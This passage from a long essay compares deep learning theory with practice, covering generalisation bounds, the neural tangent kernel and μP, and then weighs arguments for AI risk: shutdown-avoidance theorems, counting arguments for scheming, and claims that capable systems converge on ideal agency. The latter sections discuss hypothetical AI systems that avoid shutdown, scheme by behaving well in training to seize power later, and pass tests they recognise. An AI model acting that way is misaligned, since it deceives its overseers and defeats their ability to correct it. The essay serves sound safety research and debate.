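This left room for bounds that depend on the weights a network has after training. Theorists proposed several, based on how far the weights had moved from their starting values and how strongly each layer could magnify its input. Nagarajan and Kolter measured these quantities in five-layer networks trained on *m* handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with *m* ranging from 128 to 32,768. As *m* increased, the test error fell in proportion to *m*^(−0.43). But the weights also moved further and the layers magnified their inputs more, so two leading bounds rose at least as fast as *m*^0.68.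 From the smallest training set to the largest, the error fell to about one-eleventh of its original value, while the bounds rose more than fortyfold.

The networks in this experiment updated their weights after every example, and the bounds behaved better when the networks used larger batches. The result was still embarrassing, because the old penalty, though far too large, at least shrank as the data increased.

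Nagarajan and Kolter blamed *uniform convergence*, a technique used to derive nearly all these bounds. It requires a single penalty that covers every rule in the class at once, on all but a small fraction of possible training sets. They found cases where that penalty must be nearly 1, although every rule in the class generalises well.

The paper's simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. A few of the input numbers carry the right answer (the signal), and a huge number of others are random noise. After a step of gradient descent, the weights contain the signal and a copy of the noise from every training example. With the paper's constants, the signal adds 4 to the score for the right answer. The noise in a new example is unrelated to the memorised noise and adds roughly nothing,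 so the classifier is nearly always right. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set, however, the memorised noise contributes about −32, so the score falls to about −28 and the classifier gets every example wrong.

The reversed training set is as probable as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform convergence bound need not hold for a small fraction of training sets, but the excluded sets must be the same for every classifier. Each classifier has a different bad set, on which its error rate is 1 even though its error rate on new data is close to 0. The bound must therefore hold for at least one classifier's bad set. This is true even if the class contains only classifiers that gradient descent would produce.

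They found the same pattern in a network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two spheres of slightly different radius in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere, it misclassified all of them, because its boundary bulged around the points it had memorised. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale and complicated on a very small one.

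These examples leave open the possibility that some uniform convergence bounds work for some practical networks. Nagarajan and Kolter say that such bounds may still work when developers add explicit penalties on large weights. They also leave open a hypothetical bound that limits the error in one direction only. But it was wrong to assume that a guarantee for the worst member of a class would come close to describing the typical one. Generalisation bounds hold for finite networks and finite data, so they are not strictly limit arguments, but they show how a true theorem can mislead people about practice.

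### Why features stay fixed in the NTK limit

The neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018, involves a limit. A simple example is a network with one hidden layer of *n* units. Each unit computes a feature, a number that depends on the input and the unit's own weights. The network adds some features, subtracts others, and divides the total by √*n*. This keeps the output at a moderate size when training starts, because *n* random terms with random signs add up to only about √*n*.

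Suppose training has to raise the output of a network with *n* units by 1. Gradient descent divides this change among all the units, so each contributes about 1/*n*. Since the network divides every feature by √*n*, the feature itself has to change by about 1/√*n*. That is 0.1 with 100 units, 0.01 with 10,000 and 0.001 with a million. As the width goes to infinity, the output still changes by 1, but the change in each feature, and in each weight behind it, shrinks to zero. Training then adjusts how the network combines its initial random features.

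The kernel describes what follows from this. For two inputs *x* and *x*′, we calculate how steeply the output for each would change with every weight, multiply the two slopes for each weight, and add up the products:

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = Σ (slope of output for *x*) × (slope of output for *x*′), added up over all weights

If a training step on *x*′ changes the output for *x*′ by 1, the output for *x* changes by *K*(*x*, *x*′)/*K*(*x*′, *x*′). When this ratio is 0.8, the network treats the two inputs as very similar. In a finite network, the ratio can change during training as the features change. For two photographs of dogs, it might start near 0 and rise to 0.8. In the NTK limit, the ratio is fixed before training begins.

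This made the mathematics much easier. Training an infinitely wide network on the squared error becomes a standard regression problem with an exact solution, and theorists could prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss in very wide networks. Many then inferred that the large networks used in practice would behave in roughly the same way, because they are also wide.

### How real networks compared with the NTK

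Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared the two directly on CIFAR-10. They began with conditions that favoured a match, such as small learning rates and no penalty on large weights. The results depended on the type of network:

- Fully connected networks classified 46% to 48% of new images correctly, against 58% for the NTK.
- Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image, got 57% to 61%, against 67% for the NTK.
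- Convolutional networks that also average their features over the whole image got 80% to 81%, against 77% for the NTK.

The NTK did well as a learning method in the first two comparisons, where it scored higher than the finite networks, but its accuracy differed from theirs by ten points, which is an error if it is meant to describe them. Lee and colleagues found a reason for the gap in the fully connected case. A finite network's predictions vary with its random starting weights, and this variation disappears in the infinite-width limit. When they averaged the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights, accuracy rose to about 58%. The infinite network is therefore a good guide to the average of many fully connected networks.

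The infinite-width limit is a worse guide to convolutional networks, because it removes a real advantage of their design. When an image shifts sideways, the features in a convolutional layer shift with it, which should help the network recognise an object wherever it appears. In the limit, this property provably has no effect on the output unless the network also averages over the image. Lee and colleagues used shifted images to test finite networks without this averaging. Wide ones lost accuracy as quickly as fully connected networks, but a narrow one, trained with a penalty on large weights, held up much better.

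Ordinary training methods also break the correspondence. Large learning rates can carry the weights far from where they started, and weight decay, a common penalty, pulls them towards zero. Using both, along with early stopping, raised the accuracy of one version of the convolutional network without averaging from 61% to 77%, compared with 67% for the NTK.

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, asked whether the NTK was useful for three practical purposes, one of which was speeding up training. In the limit, the loss has such a simple shape that methods using both its slope and its curvature should converge very quickly, provided the slopes hardly change as the weights move. Wenger and colleagues checked this condition in a network with one hidden layer and 16 training examples, a setting that an existing theorem covers.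 The network still violated the condition at a width of ten million, and deeper networks violated it too.

They also tested an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. It gives a bonus to options it is uncertain about, so that it will try them. NTK theory supplies a formula for the size of the bonus, but this made the bonus so large that the algorithm explored almost exclusively. It often did no better than choosing at random, and making the network ten times wider did not help. A well-chosen constant bonus worked best. The algorithm's inventors had also used a constant in their experiments, instead of the value their theory recommended.

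Other researchers had reported that wide networks forget less of an old task when they learn a new one, and had suggested that this was because their weights hardly move. Wenger and colleagues confirmed this for small two-layer networks, but for larger convolutional networks only when they stopped training early. When they trained these networks to high accuracy on each task, the weights still moved a long way at every width they tried, and extra width did not reduce forgetting.

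These tests used networks whose starting weights and learning rates followed either ordinary practice or the NTK's own scaling. Wenger and colleagues note that they did not examine other infinite-width theories. Their results are evidence against applying the NTK to practical networks, but they don't show whether a different infinite-width limit would do better.

### How wide is wide enough

A defender of the NTK could reply that the networks were too narrow. One NTK theorem states that gradient descent reduces the training error exponentially fast in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer. In *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory*, Zhu (2026) verified this theorem with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. For 16 training examples of 8 numbers each, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10^15 and 5.4 × 10^15 hidden units. For 32 examples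 of 16 numbers each, it requires between 1.0 × 10^16 and 5.5 × 10^16.

The proof needs nearly all of this width to guarantee that the kernel stays close to its starting value throughout training. That requirement grows roughly as the fourth power of the number of training examples, so doubling the training set multiplies it by about 16 if nothing else changes. Showing that the random starting kernel is close to its average takes only a few hundred million units.

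The proof holds at the widths Zhu gives, but a much narrower network might behave the same way. The small networks in the forgetting experiment came close to the NTK's behaviour at widths that Wenger and colleagues could train. Still, Zhu's figures show that the theorem alone could not justify a claim about practical networks. Anyone who made such a claim was also assuming that the limiting behaviour appears at much smaller widths than the proof guarantees.

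### A different route to infinite width

Around 2018, several groups of theorists took the width to infinity in another way, called the *mean-field* limit, by dividing the sum of the features by *n* instead of √*n*. To raise the output by 1, each unit must again contribute about 1/*n*, but now its feature has to change by about 1, whatever the width. This requires a learning rate that grows with the width. The network therefore still learns new features in the limit.

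Norton's capsule and ellipsoid approach the same infinite cylinder in different ways, but different ways of widening a network lead to different infinite networks, one that learns features and one, the NTK, that does not. So showing that real networks are very wide is not enough to show that they resemble the NTK.

For some years the mean-field limit covered only networks with two layers. Greg Yang then extended it to deep networks, as Chan (2026) describes in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. Yang studied a family of rules for scaling starting weights and learning rates with width, which includes both the NTK and the mean-field limit. He found one, the *maximal update parameterisation* (μP), that lets every layer learn features at a rate that neither vanishes nor explodes as the network gets wider.

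This helped developers choose the learning rate, a hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training) that controls the size of each training step. Trying many values on a large network takes a lot of computation, and the best value for a small network is usually wrong for a large one. Suppose a unit's inputs are all 1, and one training step moves each of its weights by 0.001. The random starting weights partly cancel each other out, but the changes from training tend to push in the same direction, so the unit's total input shifts by about 0.26 with 256 inputs and 4.1 with 4,096. To keep the shift the same, developers would have to make the step 16 times smaller in the wider network. μP contains a rule of this kind for each type of layer, so developers can find a good learning rate on a narrow network and reuse it on a wide one. Chan calls this perhaps the clearest application of modern deep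 learning theory.

### Large learning rates in ordinary networks

Many developers use the *standard parameterisation* instead of μP. They start with conventional random weights and use one learning rate for the whole network. Theorists had concluded that this should work badly at large widths. Training would become unstable unless the learning rate shrank at least as fast as 1/*n*, where *n* is the width, but feature learning would vanish if it shrank that fast. In practice, these networks train stably and learn features, and the best learning rate often shrinks only about as fast as 1/√*n*. At that rate, developers who make a network a hundred times wider cut the learning rate to about a tenth of its value instead of a hundredth.

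Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, investigated why real networks departed from the infinite-width theory. They found that the networks' finite width could not be the main explanation. The discrepancy was larger in shallow networks after a single pass through the data, where small deviations have little chance to build up. Weight changes also pushed in the same direction about as strongly as the theory implied.

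The explanation turned out to be the loss function. Theorists had counted training as unstable whenever the network's raw outputs, or logits, grew without limit as the network got wider. This is reasonable for the squared error. If a logit is 1,000 too high, the error signal that drives the next update is 1,000, and the updates become unstable. But language models and most image classifiers use the cross-entropy loss, which first converts the logits into probabilities between 0 and 1. The error signal for each logit therefore cannot exceed 1, however large the logits become.

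Haas and colleagues proved that, therefore, a middle range of learning rates exists in which the logits grow without limit but the rest of the network remains stable. At the edge of this range, where the learning rate shrinks as 1/√*n*, the hidden layers of a deep network keep learning features even at infinite width, although the input layer does not. The researchers then trained image classifiers up to 16,384 units wide and language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. With plain gradient descent, the largest stable learning rate shrank roughly as 1/√*n* under the cross-entropy loss, as they had predicted. In the image classifiers, it shrank roughly as 1/*n* under the squared error, as the older theory had implied.

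However, the theory gives the largest stable learning rate, which is often but not always close to the best one. On image data, one popular scheme that sets a separate learning rate for each layer did not transfer from narrow networks to wide ones. Haas and colleagues write that the exact conditions for transfer "are still poorly understood". They also believe that many earlier conclusions about wide networks, including some from Lee and colleagues and from Wenger and colleagues, would change at the larger learning rates used in practice. If they are right, some of the evidence against infinite-width theory shows only that researchers were studying the wrong infinite network.

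### How informed readers score the record

Jacot, who helped to introduce the NTK, co-wrote *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* with Simon, Kunin and others (2026). They concede that developers still find most of their methods by trial and error, and that theory "plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". But they see a theory emerging from several kinds of work. Theorists can solve some simplified networks exactly, and can learn from limits such as infinite width. Experimenters have found simple laws that relate a network's performance to its size and data. Researchers increasingly understand how to set hyperparameters, and have found that very different networks behave in similar ways.

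The theory they have in mind resembles physics more than classical learning theory. It would predict average behaviour accurately instead of bounding the worst case, and would come with an explicit statement of where it stops applying. By that standard, the neural tangent kernel is a useful solved example with a limited range, and its failure outside that range doesn't count against it.

Chan's posts of April 2026 show how much the verdict on deep learning theory depends on which work a reader has in mind. In the first, he argues that Zhang and colleagues "arguably killed" classical deep learning theory, meaning the attempt to explain generalisation with bounds, though he admits that this exaggerates. Days later he partly retracted his pessimism, although no new experiment had appeared, because he had learned from older papers that μP grew out of earlier work on how signals pass through random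 networks. He had thought of μP as one brilliant person's isolated achievement, but now saw a research tradition that had made progress over years and whose predictions experimenters had confirmed. He still considers the results of Zhang and colleagues and of Nagarajan and Kolter "genuinely damning" for the older approach, and thinks a theory that explains why networks generalise is far from established.

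A commenter on Chan's first post thought he was judging theory by its least promising branch. The commenter compared the field to physics before the Second World War, when physicists understood hydrogen well but most materials badly, and had to combine several partial theories to say anything about the sun. Chan replied that physicists of that era already knew what the sun was made of and where its energy came from, but that nobody has a comparable account of how training produces capable systems. He suggested a less flattering comparison with Lord Kelvin, who calculated that the sun was about 20 million years old. Kelvin did not know about nuclear energy, and more work with the physics he knew would not have corrected his estimate.

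Much of this disagreement is about which questions matter. The confirmed predictions mostly concern learning rates and the size of the signals inside a network. The failed ones include attempts to explain what networks learn and why it works on new data. Arguments about the goals of trained systems resemble these failed attempts more closely. μP is evidence that infinite-width theory can guide practice, but much weaker evidence that theorists can predict which of many possible solutions training will find.

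### The cases side by side

Two older results also belong in the record. Universal approximation theorems show that a wide enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as we like, but they don't show that training will find the right weights. Nonparametric rates describe how fast any method can learn an arbitrary smooth function, and they imply that learning would be impractically slow for inputs as large as images. Real networks learn faster than this because real images have much more structure than smoothness alone.

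The table lists eight cases. As far as anyone knows, the theorem in each case is true, so the failures come from the bridge assumptions. These assumptions failed in different ways, and using wider networks would not have fixed all of them. For feature learning, theorists responded to a misleading limit by finding a better one. The cases overlap and are not a random sample, so the proportion of failures is not an estimate of how often such inferences fail.

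| Case | Theorem true | Inference to practice right | Failed step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds from VC dimension | Yes | No. Large networks generalised well. | Treating a loose upper limit on the error as an estimate of it |
| Bounds from trained weights | Yes | No. In some experiments the bounds rose while the error fell. | Assuming that a guarantee for a whole class would be close to the typical case |
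| NTK as a description of trained networks | Yes | Partly. It matched the average of many fully connected networks, but not the best convolutional ones. | Assuming that weights stay near their starting values under ordinary training |
| NTK as a guide to better algorithms | Yes | No, in three areas of application | Assuming that practical widths are close to the limit |
| Instability of large learning rates in the standard parameterisation | Yes | Right for the squared error, wrong for the cross-entropy loss | Assuming that growing logits always disrupt training |
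| Mean-field limit and μP | Yes | Largely. Networks learn features, and learning rates often transfer. | None identified, though the conditions for transfer are unclear |
| Universal approximation | Yes | Partly. Networks are very flexible, as the theorem suggests. | Assuming that training will find weights because they exist |
| Nonparametric rates | Yes | No, for images | Assuming that the data have no structure beyond smoothness |

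## The case for a heavy discount

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has compared research on optimal policies to work on other abstractions that he thinks misled the people who studied them. His examples include statistical learning theory, the field that produced the generalisation bounds, and recapitulation theory, the old idea that embryos replay the evolution of their species. He made the comparison in an online exchange with Alex Turner, the lead author of the shutdown theorem, after the theorem's first version appeared in 2019.

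### An ideal agent as a different phenomenon

Turner compared his optimal agents to the physicist's spherical cow, a crude model that we can correct later. Ngo replied that this cow also had infinite weight. Such a model predicts that the cow will swallow its surroundings like a black hole, and adding legs won't correct that prediction.

He argues that an ideal agent may not be a model of an intelligent system at all, even an inaccurate one. AIXI, he wrote, is brute-force search, "a totally different thing that happens to look the same in the infinite limit". Similarly, an optimal policy can be stored as a table that lists the best action for every state, and looking up an action in it requires no skill.

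For example, we could add any two numbers below 10,000 by looking up the answer in a table with 100 million entries, or by adding the digits and carrying. Done correctly, both methods give the same answers, so the answers don't reveal which one we are using. But the table has no entry for 12,000 + 5, while the carrying method still works. A misprint in the table also spoils only one answer, whereas someone who forgets to carry gets millions of sums wrong in the same way. Studying the table, or even a larger one, would teach us nothing about how people add.

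Ngo compared such abstractions to Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up stored replies. He thought almost everyone in his field would reject conclusions about intelligence based on Blockhead, yet many of them accepted conclusions based on abstractions just as far from reality. He also pointed out that if human neurons were arranged in the best possible way for reproduction, people would probably be born with vast knowledge, but we can't learn how people actually behave from that. Conversely, he knew almost nothing about the optimal policy for the video game StarCraft, but he could still say that AlphaStar, a program that plays it, would not take over the world.

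Turner's defence relied partly on proofs that some training algorithms eventually reach the optimal policy. He admitted in a footnote that the proofs cover only algorithms that keep a separate entry for each state, which nobody uses for serious work. Ngo answered that almost none of the interesting theoretical results extend to methods such as neural networks, so almost none of the interesting agents people train have been proven to reach the optimal policy.

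He also doubted that results about reward functions apply to the goals of trained agents. It might be very hard for gradient descent to produce a working planner but easy to produce an agent that follows rules of conduct. Like all real networks, such agents would be suboptimal, but they could do well on almost every reward function used in training without ever acquiring the goal of staying switched on.

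How much Ngo's objection weakens an argument depends on which features of the ideal agent the argument uses. The objection is very strong against claims about what AIXI would believe or explore, because they rely on its search through every program. The inference that an agent would avoid shutdown requires only that the agent notice it can't get what it wants once it is off, which even a mediocre planner could do. Ngo objects to this inference mainly because he doubts that training produces planners with goals, which is a question about neural networks, not optimality.

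### Turner's concession

Turner later added an undated note to his side of the exchange, saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring him was a serious error that made Turner's own work much less useful. The note fits his memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), posted in March of that year. There he says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving theorems about power-seeking because he had accepted the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximise reward.

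He still thinks the theorems are informative about "internal utility functions over an internal planning ontology", where an ontology is the set of concepts a system uses to represent the world. If a trained system predicts where each of its plans would lead, describes the results in its own concepts, and picks the plan it rates highest, the theorems suggest that, for most possible ratings, the plan it picks will keep it running. On this reading, someone who cites the theorems also has to show that training produces systems that plan this way and whose ratings are not among the exceptions.

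No new result prompted Turner's concession, so it is a judgement about how to use the theorems. It still deserves some weight, because few people know the theorems better than Turner, who had little to gain by conceding the point.

### Counting the ways to fail at addition

Another attack is on arguments that count possible outcomes. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) dispute one such argument for expecting AI systems to *scheme*, meaning to behave well in training to gain power later and use it for other ends. They take the argument from a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, who sets it out but prefers a looser version.

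A schemer can have almost any goal and still score well in training, because good behaviour there will help it survive to pursue that goal later, whereas a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to score well. High-scoring schemers therefore outnumber high-scoring non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Belrose and Pope parody this with an argument about overfitting, where a network fits its training data but fails on new data. A network that generalises must give the right answers to problems it has never seen, while an overfitted one can give any answers. Overfitted networks therefore outnumber those that generalise, so by this argument we should expect training to produce an overfitted one.

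Suppose a network has to add two numbers that are each 0 or 1. There are four problems and three possible answers, so there are 3^4 = 81 ways to assign answers to problems. If the training data cover three of the problems, three of the 81 assignments fit the data, and only one of those gets the fourth problem right.

Belrose and Pope apply this to an experiment by Caballero and colleagues in which a network learned to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, from 0 to 19,998. The network trained on 992 problems. A function that fits those can give any answer to each of the other 99,999,008, so 19,999^99,999,008 functions fit the training data perfectly. One picked at random would get about 5,000 of the remaining problems right, or 0.005%, and the chance of it getting more than half right is about one in 10^185,000,000. The network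 nevertheless generalised to new problems.

The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions. But Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, at least when developers scale them according to μP.

### Networks trained to fail

Tom Goldstein and colleagues, whose work Belrose and Pope describe, showed that neural networks can represent at least some of those bad functions. This matters because a defender of the count might suggest that networks can't represent most of them. Goldstein's team trained networks to sort examples into two classes, but added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of examples. These "poisoned" networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing gets 50%. Networks trained normally on the same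 task reached 98.5%.

The weights of the poisoned networks were often close to those of the good ones. So gradient descent passes near many solutions that would fit its training data but fail on other data, and it avoids them without an explicit penalty.

### Why the count depends on the counter

According to Belrose and Pope, both counting arguments rely on the *principle of indifference*, the rule that every outcome gets the same probability unless we have a reason to favour some. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%.

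*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle with its corners on the edge, and a random straight line is drawn across the circle. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we pick the line's two ends at random on the edge, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
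- If we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something. We can't answer the question until we know how someone will draw the line, and likewise we can't say what goals future AI systems will probably have until we know how training determines them.

One commenter on the post objected that friendly goals would be a tiny share of the total under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities. The post's author replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. The author argued that only a minute fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs readily. We don't know how hard it is to find a training process that produces friendly systems as readily. The author still thinks counting arguments provide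 some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers actually train AI systems. This seems right to me as a rule for priors, and it is a weaker claim than the title of Belrose and Pope's essay.

### The assumption behind both kinds of argument

The counting argument for scheming and the inference from the shutdown theorem to real systems both assume that what is true of most members of a set is probably true of the member that training selects. The second inference needs this assumption because the theorem covers most reward functions, not all of them. Turner makes the connection himself, joking that he is "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them. The counting argument is not strictly a limit argument, however, since nothing in it goes to infinity and the schemers it counts need not be ideal agents.

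This assumption clearly fails in the overfitting parody, but that failure doesn't affect every argument from ideal agents. Coherence arguments and arguments from AIXI don't rely on counting goals, so discounting them requires other reasons, such as Ngo's.

### Whether goals are different from answers

A defender could accept the parody and reply that it makes more sense to count goals than answers. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle of indifference only to the facts that explain the others. If an AI system had a general-purpose planner and a separate slot containing its goal, the goal would explain the behaviour, and counting goals might be legitimate even though counting behaviours is not.

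Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce a planner that could serve any goal. Such a planner would have to store a great deal of knowledge that its actual goal never requires, and networks trained as a whole for one task usually beat networks assembled from reusable parts. They expect AI systems to learn many habits, each triggered by certain contexts, which people may choose to describe as a goal.

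They add that even a system with an explicit objective might not pursue it in any wider sense. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose plans for operations and a second network to pick the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If the hospital generates vastly more plans, the second network will pick an odd one that happens to score well, such as staff cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plot to blackmail the management.

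This is a useful warning against assuming that more search brings a system closer to an ideal agent. But the network in the example only recognises patterns in old cases, and a system that could predict the consequences of its plans might find the blackmail. In a reply to the essay, Carlsmith also pointed out that people have explicit goals which explain what they do. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a loose sense. A co-author of the essay told another commenter that they had not meant to deny that goals will be a good description of some AI systems.

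### Turner's memo and its limits

Turner wrote his memo for a retreat after reading a draft of the essay. He concludes that counting arguments provide roughly zero evidence that language models will become schemers through pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, followed by light training on human ratings of their answers.

Turner also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* for claiming that reinforcement learning typically creates systems that seek to maximise their reward signal. In the methods developers use, the reward controls how strongly each update changes the weights. Roughly speaking, if one answer gets a reward of 2 and another gets 1, training strengthens the tendency to give the first answer about twice as much. This does not imply that the model seeks the reward, or even represents it. Bostrom had concluded that reinforcement learning looked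 unpromising, but Turner observes that it has since become one of the best tools for making AI systems behave as people intend.

Turner says in the memo that he is offering no positive argument that alignment is easy. Nor is he claiming that, because nobody understands deep learning, nobody can show it to be dangerous. He also excludes from his argument systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous and to pursue goals. He remained worried about people turning models into agents and giving them large projects, competition to automate decisions, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power.

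The exclusion of autonomous systems has mattered more since 2024, because developers now train leading models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The memo's conclusion therefore leaves out much of what they build. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay had already asked whether sceptics thought AI systems would fail to learn goal-directed reasoning even when trained directly on tasks that require it, or thought developers would never train them that way. Developers have since done so, which rules out the second answer.

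### Counting programs instead of functions

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who had used counting arguments in a talk, replied that the parody counts functions when it should count the ways of implementing them. In his example, a learner sees points along a straight line. Only one function continues the line, while countless others pass through the points and then depart from it. But many programs compute the line, since we can add comments or useless code to the shortest one.

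Suppose every program is a string of 30 bits. If a program for the line needs 10 of them, the other 20 can be anything, so 2^20 strings, or about a million, produce the line. If a program that memorises the points needs 25 bits, five remain to determine its answers elsewhere, which gives 32 strings. Strings that produce the line therefore outnumber those that memorise the points by more than 30,000 to 1. Counting programs in this way predicts generalisation, so the success of deep learning is not evidence against it.

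This is a good reply to the parody. The poisoned networks don't refute it either, because they show only that bad settings of the weights exist, not that they are common. But Hubinger still needs a count in which schemers outnumber the alternatives, and he granted that nobody understands the space of network weights well enough to produce one. Turner questioned whether Hubinger's earlier arguments had been about weights. In the talk, Hubinger had said that there was essentially one model with exactly the values its designers wanted. If he had been counting settings of the weights, there would have been a huge number of such models, since reordering just ten units in a layer gives more than 3.6 million settings that behave identically. Hubinger replied that the talk had presented the argument only at a high level.

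One of the essay's authors suggested more realistic starting points for a count: the neural network Gaussian process, which describes the functions that infinitely wide networks compute before training, and the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Hubinger said that this was exactly the sort of counting argument he liked, but that it was hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level properties. The author then challenged him to make such an argument with the Gaussian process. That argument would have rested on an infinite-width limit, and such limits have a poor record of predicting which solutions training finds.

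Steven Byrnes defended Hubinger's approach in a comment written after the release of GPT-5. He argued that counting and simplicity are two views of the same thing. His example was that the instruction "The goal is", completed by whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than the specific instruction "The goal is helpfulness" and covers a long list of possible goals. A reviewer who had rated the essay highly for its parody cut the rating sharply after reading the comment.

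The reviewer had a good counterexample in CoinRun, a game where an agent learned to run to the end of the level instead of reaching the coin. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of training episodes fixed the problem, even though an astronomical number of stranger goals also fitted the new data. Byrnes answered that a capable schemer could give the right answers in training whatever its goal was, so extra training data would not rule any goal out. He agreed that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if other considerations already rule out this sort of scheming. We can therefore use his argument to learn something about the goals of systems that are able to scheme and aware of their situation, but not to estimate how likely training is to produce a system that schemes.

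### Carlsmith's restaurants

Carlsmith prefers a deliberately vague version of the argument. He reasons that there seem to be many ways for a system to end up as a schemer and still score well, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is reason to think that training avoids them. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion about overfitting.

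Carlsmith answers that it would have been reasonable at the time. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. It is reasonable to think he probably ate Chinese food, with a chance of about 91% if he was equally likely to pick any restaurant. We then learn that he recently spent a day out in a city with 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have misled us about his day out, but Carlsmith doubts that this should change our minds much about his dinner.

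The record of deep learning is more impressive than one game of golf, since networks have generalised on a huge range of tasks. But it is still a record of one activity, and we have to guess what it implies about others, just as we would have to guess Bob's taste in food even if we knew a great deal about his taste for golf.

Carlsmith says that to make the inference, sceptics need to name a property that generalising networks have and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people argue that schemers are simpler because they can have very simple goals. Carlsmith finds this argument weak, since scheming also takes extra reasoning. Another candidate is behaving consistently on familiar and unfamiliar data, but a schemer may do that too, by pursuing the same goal throughout. If sceptics can identify such a property, Carlsmith would set the counting argument aside, because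 direct evidence about what training favours would outweigh it.

### How developers learned to avoid overfitting

Another commenter objected that people have already solved overfitting. Training a network well is not trivial, and early attempts presumably failed in many ways, including by overfitting. Developers now know how to avoid overfitting, but this does not show that they were wrong to expect it, and they do not yet know how to avoid scheming.

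This simplifies the history, since nobody designed gradient descent to avoid the bad solutions that Goldstein and colleagues found. But the comment identifies an important difference. Developers can detect overfitting by testing a network on data they held back, then change the training data or the design until the result improves. Networks seem to generalise as people want partly because people discard the ones that don't. A schemer that recognised a test would pass it, so developers could not discard schemers this way unless they could disguise their tests or inspect the system's reasoning.

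### From no evidence to 0.1%

By the end of these exchanges, nobody was defending counting functions as a way to predict what training produces, and nobody had produced a count of weights or programs that applied to real networks. An argument for AI danger that relies on "most goals" or "most systems" therefore deserves a heavy discount until its proponents explain how training selects among them.

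Belrose and Pope go further and suggest a probability of 0.1% or less that scheming will emerge spontaneously. The failure of the counting argument does not justify this figure, because it only removes a reason to think schemers are likely. A figure that low needs evidence that training actively avoids schemers, which they discuss only briefly. They suggest that deep networks behave like collections of shallow ones, which would struggle with long chains of if-then reasoning. This point is weaker now that models write out their reasoning step by step, because the length of their reasoning no longer depends on the depth of the network. They also suggest that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs do, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees a chance to escape. This is a real consideration, but language models can already change their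 answers completely when a user changes one word of a question.

The essay carried no retraction in August 2026, and Turner has kept his memo online with its conclusion unchanged.

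## The reply that ideal agents are attractors

People who argue from ideal agents often grant that the first powerful AI systems will not be ideal. They reply that several pressures push real systems towards ideal agency, so the ideal shows where those systems are heading. If they are right, Ngo's complaint that an optimal policy is nothing like a trained network is much weaker, because a system that starts out very different from an ideal agent could still become more like one.

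### The first statements of the claim

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of this reply. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is a drive to behave more like a rational economic agent. In a talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he predicted that almost every sufficiently powerful system would "converge on a particular architecture", whether its designers had used neural networks or theorem provers. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he described rational systems as an "attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves.

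Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer, gave a more careful version in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. In his version of the money pump, an agent spends $150 on taxi rides and ends up where it started. This could stop because the agent notices the waste, its programmers object to the bill, or training reinforces cheaper behaviour. Yudkowsky concludes that people will be unable to predict any large inconsistency in the agent's behaviour, because a strong optimiser can also find and remove any inconsistency that we can easily find. This is a weaker claim than that the agent will become perfectly coherent.

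Omohundro expected a system to remove its irrationalities provided that doing so was "not too expensive", and Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence requires too much computation for any agent with limited computing power.

### What an attractor claim has to supply

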